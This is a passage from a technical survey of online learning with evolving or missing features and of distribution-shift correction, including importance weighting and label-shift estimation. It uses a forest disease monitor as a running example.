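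### When labels and storage are scarce

FESL and PUFE need a label after every prediction to update both the models and their weights. Hou, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Storage Fit Learning with Feature Evolvable Streams*, extended FESL to streams in which most instances have no label. Their method, SF²EL, assumes that similar instances should get similar predictions. If labels arrive with probability $p$, the quantity that a model $f$ tries to reduce at time $t$ is

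$$J_t(f)=\frac{\mathbb{1}_t}{p}\,\ell(f(x_t),y_t)+\frac{\lambda_1}{2}\|f\|^2+\lambda_2\sum_{s<t}w_{st}\,(f(x_s)-f(x_t))^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_t$ is 1 if the label arrived and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $p$ makes up for the missing labels: if 30 percent arrive, each counts 3.3 times. The second term limits the model's complexity. The third penalises different predictions for similar instances, because the similarity $w_{st}=e^{-\|x_s-x_t\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ is close to 1 for neighbours and close to 0 for distant instances. If a ranger has labelled one tree as diseased, the model can thus extend the diagnosis to unlabelled trees with similar readings.

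The third term compares each instance with all earlier ones, which a stream learner may be unable to store. SF²EL keeps a random sample of them in a buffer of $b$ places. Once the buffer is full, the $t$-th instance enters with probability $b/t$ and replaces a random member, so every instance so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. Multiplying the sum over the buffer by $(t-1)/b$ gives an unbiased estimate of the full sum. "Storage fit" means that a device with more memory can use a larger buffer and get a less noisy estimate.

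Hou and colleagues state a bound like FESL's, with an extra term of $\sqrt{T\ln2}$, or 26.3 for 1,000 rounds, but their proof gives twice this amount for the $\eta$ they choose. The bound applies to the combined risk $J_t$, not the number of wrong predictions. It also requires $J_t$ to stay between 0 and 1, although the third term of $J_t$ adds up more comparisons as the stream goes on.

In the experiments, labels arrived for 30 percent of instances, and the buffer had 60 places. SF²EL was more accurate than a version of FESL without the similarity term on all seven datasets. Accuracy rose from 85.5 to 93.9 percent on Swiss, an artificial dataset of two intertwined spirals, but only from 75.9 to 76.8 percent on credit-a and from 68.8 to 69.0 percent on RFID, now a classification task. Hou and colleagues chose datasets in which similar instances tend to share a label, and left out more than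 20 text datasets used for FESL because they lack this property.

Buffer size mattered most on Swiss, where accuracy was 29.0 percent with 10 places, 61.7 with 20, 86.1 with 40 and 93.9 with 60. The 29.0 percent is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two classes, so a device with very little memory might do better without this method. On RFID, increasing the buffer from 10 to 60 places raised accuracy from 54.2 to 69.0 percent.

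These experiments also include bad maps, which the earlier ones lacked. On RFID, the old model reached only 57.2 percent when it used the similarity term and kept updating, while the new model reached 68.8. SF²EL stayed close to the new model, at 69.0. On HTRU_2, which has about 18,000 instances, the old model scored 94.4 percent and the new model 90.7, but SF²EL scored only 91.2. In a case like HTRU_2, a forest service that had checked its map on held-out overlap data might have chosen the old model and avoided most of this loss in accuracy.

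## Irregular feature change and the accuracy it costs

OPID and FESL each deal with one orderly change of sensors, but real networks are less orderly. Rain interrupts radio links, batteries fail at different times, and a sensor that has sent nothing for a week may start transmitting again. The forest monitor then has to predict from whatever readings arrive, without knowing which will arrive next.

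### Three kinds of irregular stream

In a trapezoidal stream, new features can appear but existing ones never disappear, as when sensors are added and none stops transmitting. If $F_t$ is the set of features available at time $t$, then $F_t\subseteq F_{t+1}$. In a capricious stream, the set can change arbitrarily from one instance to the next.

*Aux-Drop* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines a newer term, "haphazard inputs", by six properties. The data arrive as a stream. Individual readings go missing. Some features are absent at the start, although the designers know they will come. Others appear without warning, and some stop for good without notice. As a result, nobody knows the total number of features. Haphazard inputs differ from capricious streams mostly in emphasis, since a capricious stream's feature set can change arbitrarily, which already allows nearly all of this.

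A learner often cannot tell these cases apart when they happen. If the humidity sensor sends no reading on Tuesday, it may work again on Wednesday or it may have failed permanently. A method for haphazard inputs therefore has to work without this information.

### Dropping the nodes of absent features

Aux-Drop modifies a neural network so that its predictions depend less on unreliable inputs. It divides the features into base features, which are always available, and auxiliary features, which may be absent. Base features enter at the first layer, and auxiliary features enter at a later layer called the AuxLayer, where each has its own node. The AuxLayer combines the auxiliary features with the output of the previous layer.

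The method builds on dropout, a standard technique that switches off random nodes during training. Without it, a network might learn to use sap flow only in combination with humidity, so that losing the humidity sensor would make the sap-flow readings useless too. When nodes are randomly missing during training, the network tends to learn to use each node in ways that do not require all the others.

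Aux-Drop first switches off the node of every absent feature. It then switches off others at random until a fixed share $d$ of the layer is inactive. If the layer has $N$ nodes and $m$ features are absent, each remaining node is switched off with probability

$$p=\frac{Nd-m}{N-m}.$$

In a layer of 100 nodes with $d=0.3$ and 20 auxiliary features, $p$ is 30 percent when all 20 features are available, 26 percent when five are absent, and 12.5 percent when all are absent. About 70 nodes stay active in every case, so the next layer receives a steady amount of input. When a new feature appears, Aux-Drop adds a node and its connections. When a feature disappears, its weights stay frozen until it returns.

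Agarwal and colleagues tested this on SUSY, a set of a million simulated particle collisions, with two base and six auxiliary features. A network that used only the base features made 286,199 errors, and one that always had all eight features made 218,622. When each auxiliary reading was available half the time, Aux-Drop made 256,719 errors, which is 44 percent of the reduction achieved by always having all eight features. On HIGGS, a similar dataset with 21 features, the figure was 27 percent.

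In another test on SUSY, the auxiliary features started one after another, and each stopped after 400,000 instances. Aux-Drop averaged about 13,050 errors per 50,000 instances, compared with 14,310 for the network that used only the base features. Its advantage disappeared near the end, when most of the auxiliary features had stopped.

The benefit of matching nodes to absent features is less clear. On magic04, a simulated telescope dataset, with about a third of the auxiliary readings available, Aux-Drop made 6,039 errors. A variant that dropped nodes of the same layer at random made 6,124, a difference well within the variation between runs. Random dropout in every layer led to 6,433 errors. Restricting dropout to one layer therefore helped, but choosing the nodes by absent feature had no clear effect. One reason may be that every auxiliary feature feeds all the nodes in the layer, so a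 feature's own node receives it just as the others do.

Aux-Drop also made fewer errors than OLVF, an earlier linear method, on four smaller datasets. But error counts can mislead when one class is much more common than the other. In svmguide3, 76 percent of the 1,243 instances belong to one class, so always predicting that class produces 296 errors, one fewer than Aux-Drop made. In a8a, census data for predicting income, always predicting the more common class produces 7,841 errors, and Aux-Drop made 7,851 when the features arrived as a trapezoidal stream. It did better than this, with 6,711 errors, when three quarters of the auxiliary readings were available throughout.

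### A simpler baseline

Buckchash, Biswas and colleagues (2024) proposed HapNet, which needs no special layer, in *Hedging Is Not All You Need*. It uses self-attention, the mechanism behind transformers, to combine features with weights it recalculates for each instance. During training, HapNet makes several copies of an instance and hides different auxiliary readings in each. This has the same purpose as dropout, but hides inputs instead of switching off nodes.

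HapNet did clearly better than Aux-Drop on Italy Power Demand, where the task is to tell from 24 electricity readings whether a day falls in the winter half of the year. With half the auxiliary readings available, HapNet's average loss was 0.45, compared with 0.60 for Aux-Drop. Giving each answer a probability of one half would give a loss of 0.69. On the other four datasets, HapNet made fewer errors than Aux-Drop on a8a, slightly more on two small datasets, and many more on magic04, with 6,392 against Aux-Drop's 5,537.

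Buckchash and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the readings arrive as a shortened list that does not identify the sensors. On the power data, with 80 percent of the auxiliary readings available, a version of HapNet adapted to this case got 513 of 1,096 instances wrong, close to the error rate expected from guessing. Ordinary HapNet, which received the sensor identity with each reading, got 146 wrong. A forest service would benefit from having every sensor transmit its identity with each reading.

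### What a wider comparison found

*Online Learning under Haphazard Input Conditions* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field and compares nine methods on 20 datasets. It uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent. Some earlier rankings are reversed under this measure. On the a8a dataset with 75 percent of the readings available, OLVF scored 70.6 and Aux-Drop 62.9, although Aux-Drop had made far fewer errors than OLVF in the original comparison.

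No method was best at every dataset size. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for four of the methods. Small datasets have up to 10,000 instances, and large ones have more than 100,000.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynFo | 68.3 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |
| OVFM | 66.8 | 65.4 | 57.1 | 63.1 |
| OLVF | 61.2 | 63.1 | 52.0 | 58.8 |
| Aux-Drop | 59.3 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

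DynFo combines many one-question decision trees. OVFM estimates missing features from the available ones, using correlations it has found between them, and then applies a linear classifier. The overall average weights each size group equally, although 14 of the datasets are small and only three are large. The reviewers include inventors of Aux-Drop, so favouritism is unlikely to explain their finding that it trails on small data. They also withheld some of the methods' usual advantages by ensuring that no feature was always available and by limiting methods that store instances to 20 of them.

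Fifteen of the datasets had simulated gaps. On the five with real gaps, OLVF had the best average. On spam emails, where each word is a feature, it scored 99.6 percent and Aux-Drop scored 62.1 percent. This is surprising because Agarwal and colleagues also found that one of OLVF's two components never learns. That component's weights start at zero, and the update formula keeps them there, so OLVF is essentially a linear classifier on the available features.

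The reviewers suggest that having many features (7,500 in the emails) hurts the more complex methods. Another, simpler reason may be that a "missing" feature in an email is a word that does not occur, so treating it as zero loses no information. A sensor that sends no reading is different, because the temperature it should have measured still exists. The email result is therefore weak evidence of which method would suit the forest.

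### Turning readings into pictures

A year later, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Haphazard Inputs as Images in Online Learning*, avoided the changing input size by drawing each instance as a bar chart of 224 by 224 pixels. In their method, HI², each feature has its own colour, and the height of its bar shows how many standard deviations, up to three, the reading is above or below the feature's mean so far. Absent features get no bar. A network pretrained on photographs classifies the chart and updates its weights when the label arrives.

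On magic04, with 75 percent of the readings available, HI² reached a balanced accuracy of 74.3 percent, compared with 63.2 percent for Aux-Drop, the best of ten earlier methods. On SUSY, HI² led Aux-Drop by only about half a point. On HIGGS, it was slightly behind Aux-Drop when 25 percent of the readings were available. On a8a, it was behind a linear method at all three levels of availability.

The test also put OVFM at a greater disadvantage than the review did, because it limited OVFM to two stored instances. On magic04 with half the readings available, OVFM scored 54.1 percent in this test and 61.1 percent in the review. HI² scored 67.1 percent, higher than either OVFM result.

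Using pie charts lowered the magic04 result from 74.3 to 70.3 percent, because the slices share one circle and each slice's size therefore depends on the other readings. With the published spacing, a bar chart has room for at most 172 bars. Beyond that, the method draws a larger chart and shrinks it, which can lose detail. Each SUSY instance took about 21 milliseconds on a powerful server, which is fast enough for hourly readings, but a battery-powered device among the trees probably could not run the network.

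### Filling a lost feature with its mean

Most models for tabular data require a fixed list of features and cannot run if one is missing. Practitioners therefore fill the gap with an estimate, which is called imputation. The simplest estimate is the feature's average in the training data.

Suppose the true relation is

$$y=3a+b+\varepsilon,$$

where $a$, $b$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise is independent of the rest. A model with the correct weights has an expected squared error of 1, which comes from the noise. If sensor $a$ fails, mean filling sets it to 0 and the model predicts $b$. The error is then $3a+\varepsilon$, with an expected square of $9+1=10$. This is true whatever the correlation between $a$ and $b$, because mean filling makes no use of it.

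If the correlation is $\rho$, the best linear estimate of $a$ is $\rho b$, which leaves a variance of $1-\rho^2$ unexplained. The expected squared error becomes

$$9(1-\rho^2)+1,$$

or 4.24 for $\rho=0.8$. Retraining a linear model on $b$ alone would give the same result, with a weight of 3.4 instead of 1. Estimating $a$ from $b$ has the advantage that it needs no new labels, only earlier data in which both sensors worked.

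Mean filling can even be worse than using no sensors. If $\rho=-0.8$, the variance of $y$ is 6.2, so always predicting the mean of $y$ gives an expected squared error of 6.2, while the mean-filled model's error is still 10. The best weight for $b$ alone is now −1.4, but the model still uses 1.

### How much accuracy tabular models lose

*TabFSBench* measured such losses for 24 models, including decision trees, deep networks and language models, on twelve datasets. It removed features from the test data in four ways: one at a time; most correlated with the label first; least correlated first; and at random. It replaced removed numerical features with their training mean and categorical ones with their most common value.

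The benchmark reports a gap,

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{score after removal}-\text{starting score}}{\text{starting score}},$$

which is a relative change. A gap of −0.310 would take a model from an accuracy of 90 percent to 62 percent, a drop of 28 percentage points. The table gives average gaps in accuracy for binary classification, with each model's rank by accuracy among the 24.

| Model | Type | Rank before removal | Gap, 20% removed | Gap, 80% removed | Rank, 80% removed |
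|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | trees | 2 | −0.035 | −0.238 | 5 |
| LightGBM | trees | 5 | −0.065 | −0.310 | 22 |
| Llama3-8B | language model | 6 | −0.045 | −0.244 | 13 |
| TabLLM | language model for tables | 9 | −0.022 | −0.066 | 1 |
| NODE | deep network | 22 | −0.009 | −0.109 | 14 |

With 80 percent of the features removed, LightGBM lost nearly five times as large a share of its accuracy as TabLLM. But a small loss can also mean that a model was inaccurate to begin with. With 20 percent removed, NODE lost a smaller share than TabLLM but ranked 23rd. The difference is clearer in the regression results. With 80 percent of the features removed, the error of DANets, a deep network, rose by only 0.7 percent, while CatBoost's rose by 135 percent. CatBoost still ranked second of 20 models, and DANets ranked 17th.

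TabLLM's figures also need some caution. When every feature is missing, mean filling makes all the test instances identical, so a classifier can only give them all the same label. TabLLM's accuracy then fell by an average of 8 percent from its starting level, compared with 35 percent for LightGBM. Such a small loss suggests either that TabLLM started not far above the accuracy of giving every instance the same label, or that its text input still contained some information about the instances. Its first place at 80 percent is better evidence of robustness than its gap, because the ranking is based on actual accuracy.

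Some of the loss comes from filling in the missing values. Models trained directly on the remaining features consistently did better than the original models with filled gaps, as in the example with $a$ and $b$. The measured drops in accuracy therefore apply to one crude way of filling gaps, and a forest service that estimated lost readings from nearby sensors might lose less.

*TabFSBench* also found that performance fell more when the removed features had a higher total correlation with the label. The correlation between that total and the drop in performance was 0.74, probably partly because the total grows with the number of features removed. For a single sensor, correlation with the label can be a poor guide to how much its loss raises the error. In the worked example with $\rho=0.8$, $a$ and $b$ have similar correlations with $y$, 0.96 and 0.86, but under mean filling losing $a$ raises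 the squared error from 1 to 10, while losing $b$ raises it only to 2.

The benchmark tests only the loss of features, because adding features cannot worsen the predictions of ordinary tabular models, which ignore any feature they were not trained on. But these models also miss any improvement a new feature could bring. If a monitor has been using $b$ alone and a sensor for $a$ is added, ignoring $a$ keeps the squared error at 4.24, while a model that learned to use $a$ could reduce it to nearly 1.

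The benchmark used the 2023 version of TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables. Its successor has since had its own open-environment test. Newer models may also handle missing values without filling them in. *Data Language Models* (Erol, Pezzoli and Kelahmet, 2026) presents Schema-1, a network that was trained on more than 2.3 million tables and takes the pattern of missing values as part of its input. It can also estimate the missing values, and its average error was lower than that of classical statistical methods and leading large language models. Better estimates should reduce the prediction accuracy lost when a sensor fails, as in the example with $a$ and $b$, but reconstruction error does not measure that loss.

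## Kinds of distribution change and how each is corrected

A forest monitor trained on summer readings can fail in winter, even when every sensor works and no new disease appears, because the joint distribution of readings and diagnoses, $P(x,y)$, may have changed. The foresters could retrain it if they had enough labels from the new conditions. Otherwise, correcting the model requires an assumption about which part of the distribution has stayed the same. The simplest case is a single change between training and use.

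### What changes and what stays fixed

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

| Kind | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | A wet year brings more humid days, but a humid day leads to infection as often as before |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | Rust spreads from 10 to 40 percent of trees, but rusty trees give the same readings as before |
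| Concept drift | $P(y\mid x)$ | nothing in particular | Low sap flow indicates rust in summer and a healthy, dormant tree in winter |

Zhou defines label shift, under the name prior probability shift, as a change in $P(y)$ with $P(y\mid x)$ fixed. The usual definition fixes $P(x\mid y)$ instead, as in Kimura and Hino (2024), *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Zhou's version is a special case of covariate shift, because $P(y)=\int P(y\mid x)P(x)\,dx$ can change under a fixed $P(y\mid x)$ only if $P(x)$ changes too. The standard correction for label shift works only with the usual definition.

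The direction of causation can help in choosing between the assumptions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) follows earlier work in linking covariate shift to predicting effects from causes, and label shift to predicting causes from effects. Humidity causes infection, so covariate shift suits forecasting infection from the weather. Rust reduces sap flow, so label shift suits diagnosing rust from sap flow. But if a drought both reduces sap flow and makes trees more vulnerable to rust, neither assumption holds exactly.

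### Reweighting the training data

Under covariate shift, the training data contain the right labels but the wrong mix of inputs. Importance weighting corrects the mix. Let $p_{\text{tr}}$ and $p_{\text{te}}$ be the input densities in training and in use. The risk in use is

$$\iint L(f(x),y)\,p_{\text{te}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy=\iint \frac{p_{\text{te}}(x)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x)}\,L(f(x),y)\,p_{\text{tr}}(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,dx\,dy.$$

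The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each loss weighted by $w(x)=p_{\text{te}}(x)/p_{\text{tr}}(x)$. The learner can therefore minimise the weighted average loss on its training examples.

Suppose 90 percent of the training days were dry and 10 percent wet, and the coming year will have equal numbers of each. Dry days get a weight of $0.5/0.9=5/9$ and wet days a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. If a model errs on 2 percent of dry days and 20 percent of wet ones, its ordinary training error is 3.8 percent. The weighted error is

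$$0.9\times\tfrac{5}{9}\times0.02+0.1\times5\times0.20=0.11,$$

which is the error it will have in the coming year.

The training inputs must cover the test inputs. If the training data had no wet days, for instance, a wet day would need a weight of $0.5/0$, which is undefined. Weighting is not always necessary. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, unweighted training is enough when the family of models contains the true relation between inputs and labels (presented in Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). Weights matter more when the family does not contain that relation. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve cannot be accurate everywhere, and the weights make it accurate where the new inputs will be.

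In practice, nobody knows the two densities, but it is possible to estimate their ratio directly. Least-squares importance fitting, one of several methods that Kimura and Hino describe, looks for a function $\hat r$ close to $w$. Because $w\,p_{\text{tr}}=p_{\text{te}}$, expanding the squared error gives

$$\int(\hat r-w)^2\,p_{\text{tr}}\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[\hat r(x)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{te}}[\hat r(x)]+\text{constant}.$$

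Both averages can be computed from unlabelled inputs alone. The estimate becomes much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One remedy is to construct intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. For example, a ratio of 1,000 can be estimated as the product of three ratios of 10, each of which is easier to estimate.

### When a few examples dominate

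Even with exact weights, the weighted average can be unreliable. *FOSSIL* (2025) uses a standard measure of this problem, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 training days were wet, the weights of 5 and $5/9$ give an effective sample size of 360. If only one day was wet, its weight is 500 and the others have weights of about 0.5. The effective sample size is then 4, and the estimate for half of the coming year depends on that one wet day.

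Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this into a guarantee. Let $\hat R_w(f)$ be the weighted average loss of a fixed model on $m$ examples, with losses between 0 and 1 and weights of at most $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f)\le\hat R_w(f)+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3m}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{tr}}[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the two extra terms add up to 0.14 in the example with 100 wet days. With one wet day in a thousand, they exceed 2, so the bound is useless because the risk cannot exceed 1.

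Cortes and colleagues found in an experiment that more data may not solve the problem. They trained linear classifiers on bell-shaped clusters and tested them on wider clusters with partly different centres. When the training spread was 0.75 times the test spread, weighting worked well after relatively few examples. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50 percent after 5,000 examples. For such distributions, the average squared weight is finite only if the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the test spread. Below that, a few points at the edge of the training data get very large weights and mostly determine the classifier.

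Two common remedies limit the weights at the cost of some bias. One raises them to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The other uses relative weights,

$$\frac{p_{\text{te}}(x)}{(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{tr}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{te}}(x)},$$

which cannot exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.5$, the single wet day's weight falls from 500 to about 22 under the first remedy and to 2 under the second. But its share of the total weight falls from 50 percent to 3 percent and 0.3 percent. The estimate becomes stable mainly because it ignores wet days again, so the foresters would do better to collect more wet-day data.

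In experiments with artificial data and CIFAR-10 images, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) supports an earlier finding that importance weights clearly affect a neural network early in training, but that this effect then fades. One likely reason is that a large network can fit nearly every training example. When all the losses are close to zero, multiplying them by different weights changes little.

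### Estimating how common each class has become

Correcting label shift requires only one weight per class, $w(y)=p_{\text{te}}(y)/p_{\text{tr}}(y)$. The new data have no labels, so their class frequencies cannot be counted directly. Black box shift estimation, introduced by Lipton and colleagues, estimates them using the errors of an existing classifier.

Suppose a medical test flags 80 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones. In the training population, 10 percent were sick, so the test flagged $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.1=17$ percent of patients. In a new population it flags 38 percent. Under label shift, sick patients look as they did before, and so do healthy ones, so the rates of 80 and 10 percent still apply. If $\pi$ is the new share of sick patients, then

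$$0.38=0.80\,\pi+0.10\,(1-\pi),\qquad \pi=\frac{0.38-0.10}{0.70}=0.40.$$

Sick patients are therefore four times as common as in training, and healthy ones two thirds as common. The weights are $w(\text{sick})=0.4/0.1=4$ and $w(\text{healthy})=0.6/0.9=2/3$.

These weights can correct individual predictions without retraining. By Bayes' rule, $p(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. Only the second factor has changed, so

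$$p_{\text{te}}(y\mid x)=\frac{w(y)\,p_{\text{tr}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_k w(k)\,p_{\text{tr}}(k\mid x)}.$$

A patient whom a well-calibrated model previously scored at 50 percent now gets

$$\frac{4\times0.5}{4\times0.5+\frac{2}{3}\times0.5}\approx0.86.$$

Every patient's odds of being sick are six times higher, so a patient whose old score was 14 percent is now as likely to be sick as healthy.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of training cases that the classifier puts in class $i$ and that belong to class $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of new cases it puts in class $i$. Then $\mu=Cw$, and the weights are $w=C^{-1}\mu$. In the example,

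$$\begin{pmatrix}0.38\\0.62\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.08&0.09\\0.02&0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4\\2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The classifier can be inaccurate, but the matrix $C$, called the confusion matrix, must have an inverse. If a test flagged sick and healthy patients at the same rate, its results could not be used to estimate how common each group is. Every class in the new data must also have training examples, so the method cannot handle new diseases.

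A weak test makes the estimate imprecise. With 200 new patients, the flagged share of 38 percent has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.70 gives a standard error of 4.9 points for the estimated share of sick patients. If the test flagged 50 percent of the sick and 40 percent of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.10 and the standard error about 35 points. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting the confusion matrix can similarly amplify errors in it.

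The estimate can be negative. If the first test flagged only 8 percent of new patients, the formula would estimate that −3 percent of them were sick. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because training with a negative weight would reward wrong answers. They also suggest correcting the classifier only after a statistical test has found a change in its outputs, since an unnecessary correction adds noise. When half the examples of one digit in MNIST were removed from training, such a test detected the shift more often than a leading method that compared the images themselves.

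Black box shift estimation discards information when it reduces each case to a class. A competing method chooses the weights that make the new cases' full scores most probable:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sum_y w(y)\,f_y(x_i),$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that its mean squared error can be between a half and a tenth of that of the confusion-matrix method. But its guarantee requires calibrated scores, which means that half of the patients with a score of 50 percent really are sick.

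For example, a classifier might be right 80 percent of the time for both classes but always report 90 percent confidence. It was trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, but 80 percent of the new population is sick. It flags $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68$ percent of the new patients as sick. The likelihood method treats 0.9 and 0.1 as the true rates at which sick and healthy patients are flagged. It solves $0.68=0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)$ for the proportion of sick patients, $\pi$, and gets 72.5 percent instead of 80. No amount of unlabelled data would correct this error. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way, so practitioners first adjust the networks' scores using labelled data from the training period.

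### The wrong assumption gives the wrong answer

The medical example gives a different answer under covariate shift. In training, $0.08/0.17=47$ percent of flagged patients were sick, as were $0.02/0.83=2.4$ percent of the others. If the flag is the only input and those probabilities have stayed the same, the new share of sick patients is

$$0.38\times0.47+0.62\times0.024\approx0.19.$$

The same unlabelled results imply that 19 percent are sick under the first assumption and 40 percent under the second. A score of 50 percent stays the same under the first but rises to 86 percent under the second.

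More detailed inputs can sometimes rule out label shift. If label shift holds, the training inputs should match the new inputs once the classes are reweighted, and Lipton and colleagues propose a test for this. When the only input is a single yes-or-no result, the two always match, because the weights are calculated to make them match. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it allows any change in the inputs, so no set of unlabelled inputs can contradict it as long as the training data cover them. Lipton and colleagues recommend their method as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold, but the gap between 19 and 40 percent is a good reason to label some new cases first.

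### Why unlabelled inputs can hide concept drift

Suppose a model learns to diagnose rust in trees from their sap flow. In the training data, the half of the trees with low sap flow have rust and the rest are healthy. A year later, drought causes all the low readings, while a new strain of rust infects the other half of the trees without affecting their sap flow. Half the readings are still low, but the model now misdiagnoses every tree.

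A detector that uses only readings cannot detect this drift. The readings have the same distribution with and without it, so the detector raises the alarm equally often in both cases. Some concept drift also changes $P(x)$, and then a detector may react, but its alarm does not show whether the relation between readings and disease has changed too. A few labels are much more useful. If the monitor used to be wrong about 5 percent of trees and a ranger finds 20 errors in a random sample of 100, something has almost certainly changed.

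### What the impossibility theorems prove

The hope behind domain adaptation is that labelled data from one distribution, the source, and unlabelled data from another, the target, are together enough to predict well on the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might justify this hope:

- The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as measured by a distance that depends on the family of models.
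- Some model in the family has a low joint error, meaning that its source error and target error add up to a small number. The lowest such sum is called $\lambda$.
- Covariate shift holds.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a small $\lambda$ are together enough. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either condition.

An example for the first theorem uses models that label a tree as diseased if its reading is below some threshold. The training readings are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 1, all from healthy trees. The target readings are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on. Any interval contains almost the same number of readings from each set. No reading occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are.

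Suppose the target trees are either all healthy or all diseased. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it produces the same model. Each prediction is right in exactly one case, so the model's error rates in the two cases add up to 100 percent, and at least one of them is 50 percent or more. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for every learner and every sample size, some labelling gives an error of at least 50 percent with probability at least one half.

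The second theorem covers a small $\lambda$ with dissimilar inputs, and its proof shows how importance weighting can increase error. Suppose the training readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and all the trees are diseased except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The target readings all lie above 0.9. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the training data. With weights, only that top tenth counts, so the best threshold is 1. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100 percent to zero if the target trees are diseased, but raises it from zero to 100 percent if they are healthy. The healthy case violates the covariate shift assumption in this simple version, but the proof avoids that by alternating training and target readings above 0.9, as in the first theorem.

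Both theorems describe worst cases. A forest in which trees with a reading of 0.03 are healthy and those with 0.02 and 0.04 are diseased is implausible, and assuming that similar readings have similar labels would rule it out. Training data that include every target reading would also help, but the required amount can be impractical. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the total sample size must grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found that in some settings most of that sample can be unlabelled target data, which are usually much cheaper. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) objects to a related hardness proof because it covers only some adaptation problems. The objection is correct, but a forest service would still need a reason to believe that its own problem is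 one of the easier ones.

More recent theory has improved the guarantees without removing the obstacle. A standard bound says that the target error of a model $h$ is at most its source error, plus $\lambda$, plus a discrepancy that unlabelled data can estimate. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that a different training method can remove the first term. It makes the quantity

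$$\sup_{f\in H}\Big(\Pr_{\text{te}}[h(x)\ne f(x)]-\Pr_{\text{tr}}[y\ne f(x)]\Big)$$

small, so that $h$ disagrees with each candidate $f$ on the target inputs about as often as $f$ errs in training, or less. If this quantity is at most $\epsilon$, the target error is at most $\lambda+\epsilon$. With a source error of 5 percent, a $\lambda$ of 10 percent and a discrepancy of 8 percent, the old bound is 23 percent and the new one about 18.

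The learner can compute this quantity without target labels and return no model when the quantity is too large. But the learners that Stavropoulos studies must return a model whenever the source and target inputs have the same distribution, as they did in the drought example. In that example, $\lambda$ is large because the labels have reversed, and the learner can't estimate it without target labels. The guarantee still holds but allows a very high error.

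### Adapting without target data

Domain generalisation is harder because no target data are available, labelled or unlabelled. The usual approach is to train on several source domains in the hope that what they share also holds elsewhere. For example, the service might train a monitor on forests in three regions and then install it in a fourth.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) bounds the target error by the average source error plus a term for the distance between the source and target domains. Ordinary training reduces only the source error and may increase the distance, for example if the model learns to recognise a region's soil instead of the disease. Since the distance to an unknown target can't be measured, the method treats each source domain in turn as a stand-in for the target. This tests whether the model can handle differences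 like those among the three source regions, but the fourth region, the target, may differ in some other way.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem showing that a learner restricted to a given family of models can fail without target data, however many labelled source examples it has. This can happen even under covariate shift, and even when the training data cover the target so well that no importance weight exceeds 2, because the source examples don't show which part of the training inputs the target will contain. A modest unlabelled sample from the fourth region could show this, so it is worth collecting one before the monitor goes into use.

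Test-time adaptation collects this information while the model is in use. The model adjusts its weights on each unlabelled batch, often by making its predictions more confident. *DOME* (2026) combines this with learned descriptions of the image domain. It was 66.7 percent accurate on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as blur, compared with 66.4 percent for DeYO and 66.3 percent for FOA, two other adaptation methods. On ImageNet-R, which contains changes of artistic style, it tied with DeYO at 68.7 percent.

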